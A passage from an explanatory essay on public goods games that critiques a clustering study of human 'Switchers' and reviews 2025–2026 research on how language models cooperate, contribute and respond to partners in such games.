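A cluster counted as Switchers if it met three conditions: the correlation between its members' intentions in one round and the next was below 0.15, their estimated chance of switching was above 35 percent a round, and their more likely intention changed more often than about once every four rounds. The clusters that met all three contained 628 of the 2,938 people, which gives the figure of 21.4 percent.

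That figure depends heavily on the length of the games. Switchers made up 41 percent of players in the 7-round games, 34 percent in the 10-round games and 10 percent in the 20-round games, and there were none in the 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people may experiment at first and settle down with experience. But the games of different lengths came from different experiments, and short series tend to understate correlations. With seven observations, a true correlation of 0.4 would be estimated at roughly 0.1 on average, which is low enough to meet the first condition.

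The clusters also describe individuals only loosely. In the ten-round games, they explain 29.5 percent of the variance in people's trajectories. About 27 percent of participants were closer to another cluster than to their own. The researchers classified whole clusters, not individuals, so some of the 628 people may not have switched much themselves.

Even when the method correctly detects a change in someone's behaviour, an intention to defect doesn't necessarily reflect a selfish preference. The table includes what others contributed, but not what the player expected. Suppose two perfect matchers expect the others to contribute 10 and 2 tokens respectively, and both then see them contribute 5. Under the belief rule that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated, they will now expect about 7.9 and 3.3 tokens and contribute those amounts. They have the same preferences and saw the same contributions,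 so a model that leaves out beliefs can explain the difference only by different intentions or noise.

Hausladen and colleagues acknowledge that people with different motives may follow similar contribution paths, but their practical advice doesn't depend on knowing the motive. If Switchers often start cooperating again after a brief defection, their partners may do better to wait than to retaliate at once.

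### How do language models play?

Researchers have also had language models, the systems behind chatbots, play these games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. In every round, each copy joined one of two groups and then decided how much to contribute to that group's pot. Members of only one group could pay to reward or punish each other.

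| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share contributing 5 tokens or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, contributed less than the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count any contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free riding, not only contributions of zero. They conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make models more cooperative. But more reasoning didn't always reduce contributions, since o3-mini's average contribution rose with each higher reasoning setting.

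The choice of groups makes the results harder to compare with the standard game. Each group's pot was multiplied by 1.6 and shared among its members, so a contributor's return depended on how many had joined. In a group of seven, each token returned about 0.23 tokens to its contributor. A model alone in its group would have profited by contributing, because it would have got back 1.6 tokens for each one. The possibility of punishment also gave selfish players a reason to contribute.

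Newer models differ too much for any general statement about reasoning models to fit them all. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

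Affonso also measured how often models cooperated after their partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first three behave like conditional cooperators, at least in these games, while GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of what its partner does. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more after a defection, although it had contributed more than any other model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. A model's generosity in one game therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

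Models that respond similarly to their partners can still differ in why they cooperate. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, which suggests it was cooperating to influence its partner. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, when cooperating could no longer influence its partner. The strongest models completed only one trial in each condition, so their exact percentages are uncertain.

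### Do models respond to expected contributions as people do?

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 models something close to the strategy method. Each model was shown the others' average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, and chose its own. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers. For comparison, the average schedule in Zurich rises by 0.425. The smallest of the three models raised its contribution by only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens.

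But in the repeated game, contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, whereas they fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the human data that Teo used for comparison. Teo attributes the lack of decline to the models not revising their beliefs as the game goes on.

Another explanation is possible, because partial matching doesn't always make contributions fall. Suppose every player contributes 5 tokens plus 0.55 times the average contribution they expect from the others. Contributions would settle at about 11 tokens, and a group that started at 10 would contribute slightly more over time. We therefore need to know how much a model contributes when others contribute nothing, as well as how strongly it responds to their contributions.

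In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found a similar difference in ten-round games with the standard marginal return of 0.4. Eight of eleven openly available models began close to the human starting benchmark of 50 percent, but none ended close to the final benchmark of 15 percent. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, and three contributed the same. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell, from 15 percent to zero. A simple simulated conditional cooperator reproduced human behaviour much better, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 percent.

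*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested one newer model from each of five companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players had 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 units in total, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept. Because this is a threshold game, contributing can be in a player's own interest.

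Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, although contributing then only lost them money. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed less at zero risk.

To see whether the models responded to their partners, Huynh and colleagues grouped each one with five programmed players. In one condition the five never contributed, so the target was out of reach even if the model gave all 40 of its units. A perfect matcher or a selfish player would have stopped contributing after seeing this. But every model still contributed at least some of the time when every contribution was a loss, and two kept contributing after the group's success or failure was certain.

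Information about a partner can still change what models do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their partners were to them, which gives a model reason to expect its partner to make the same choice. This led to cooperation in several games, but it was hardest to achieve in the public goods game, where only Gemini cooperated at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60 percent, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

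### Playing the game and understanding the players

We can't tell from a language model's own play what it would infer about a person. A model could contribute nothing itself and still correctly predict that a disappointed cooperator would contribute again with better partners. Similarly, one that always contributes might wrongly attribute selfishness to everyone who gives nothing.

A model's play can also fail to reflect what it understands about the same game. Huynh and colleagues separately asked the models whether contributing an equal share or contributing nothing would earn more on average. Several answered correctly at different levels of risk but barely changed their contributions, so judging their understanding by their play would have underestimated it.

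To test what a model infers about people, researchers could show it the record from the start of this section, in which a player contributes 12, 6, 2 and then 1 token, and ask what she would contribute if the others were certain to give 10 tokens each. If the record didn't include what she expected the others to give, a good answer would be a wide range. If it showed that she had expected 12, 6, 2 and 1, the prediction should be close to 10. If she had expected 12 every time, the prediction should be much lower, because by the end she was giving 1 token while expecting 12 from the others.

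Researchers could check the predictions by offering real players the same guarantee. They should also describe the game in unfamiliar terms, because a model's training data may include texts about conditional cooperation, and the model may repeat the textbook answer without using the record. Small changes in presentation can also matter. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two options in a prisoner's dilemma, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points.
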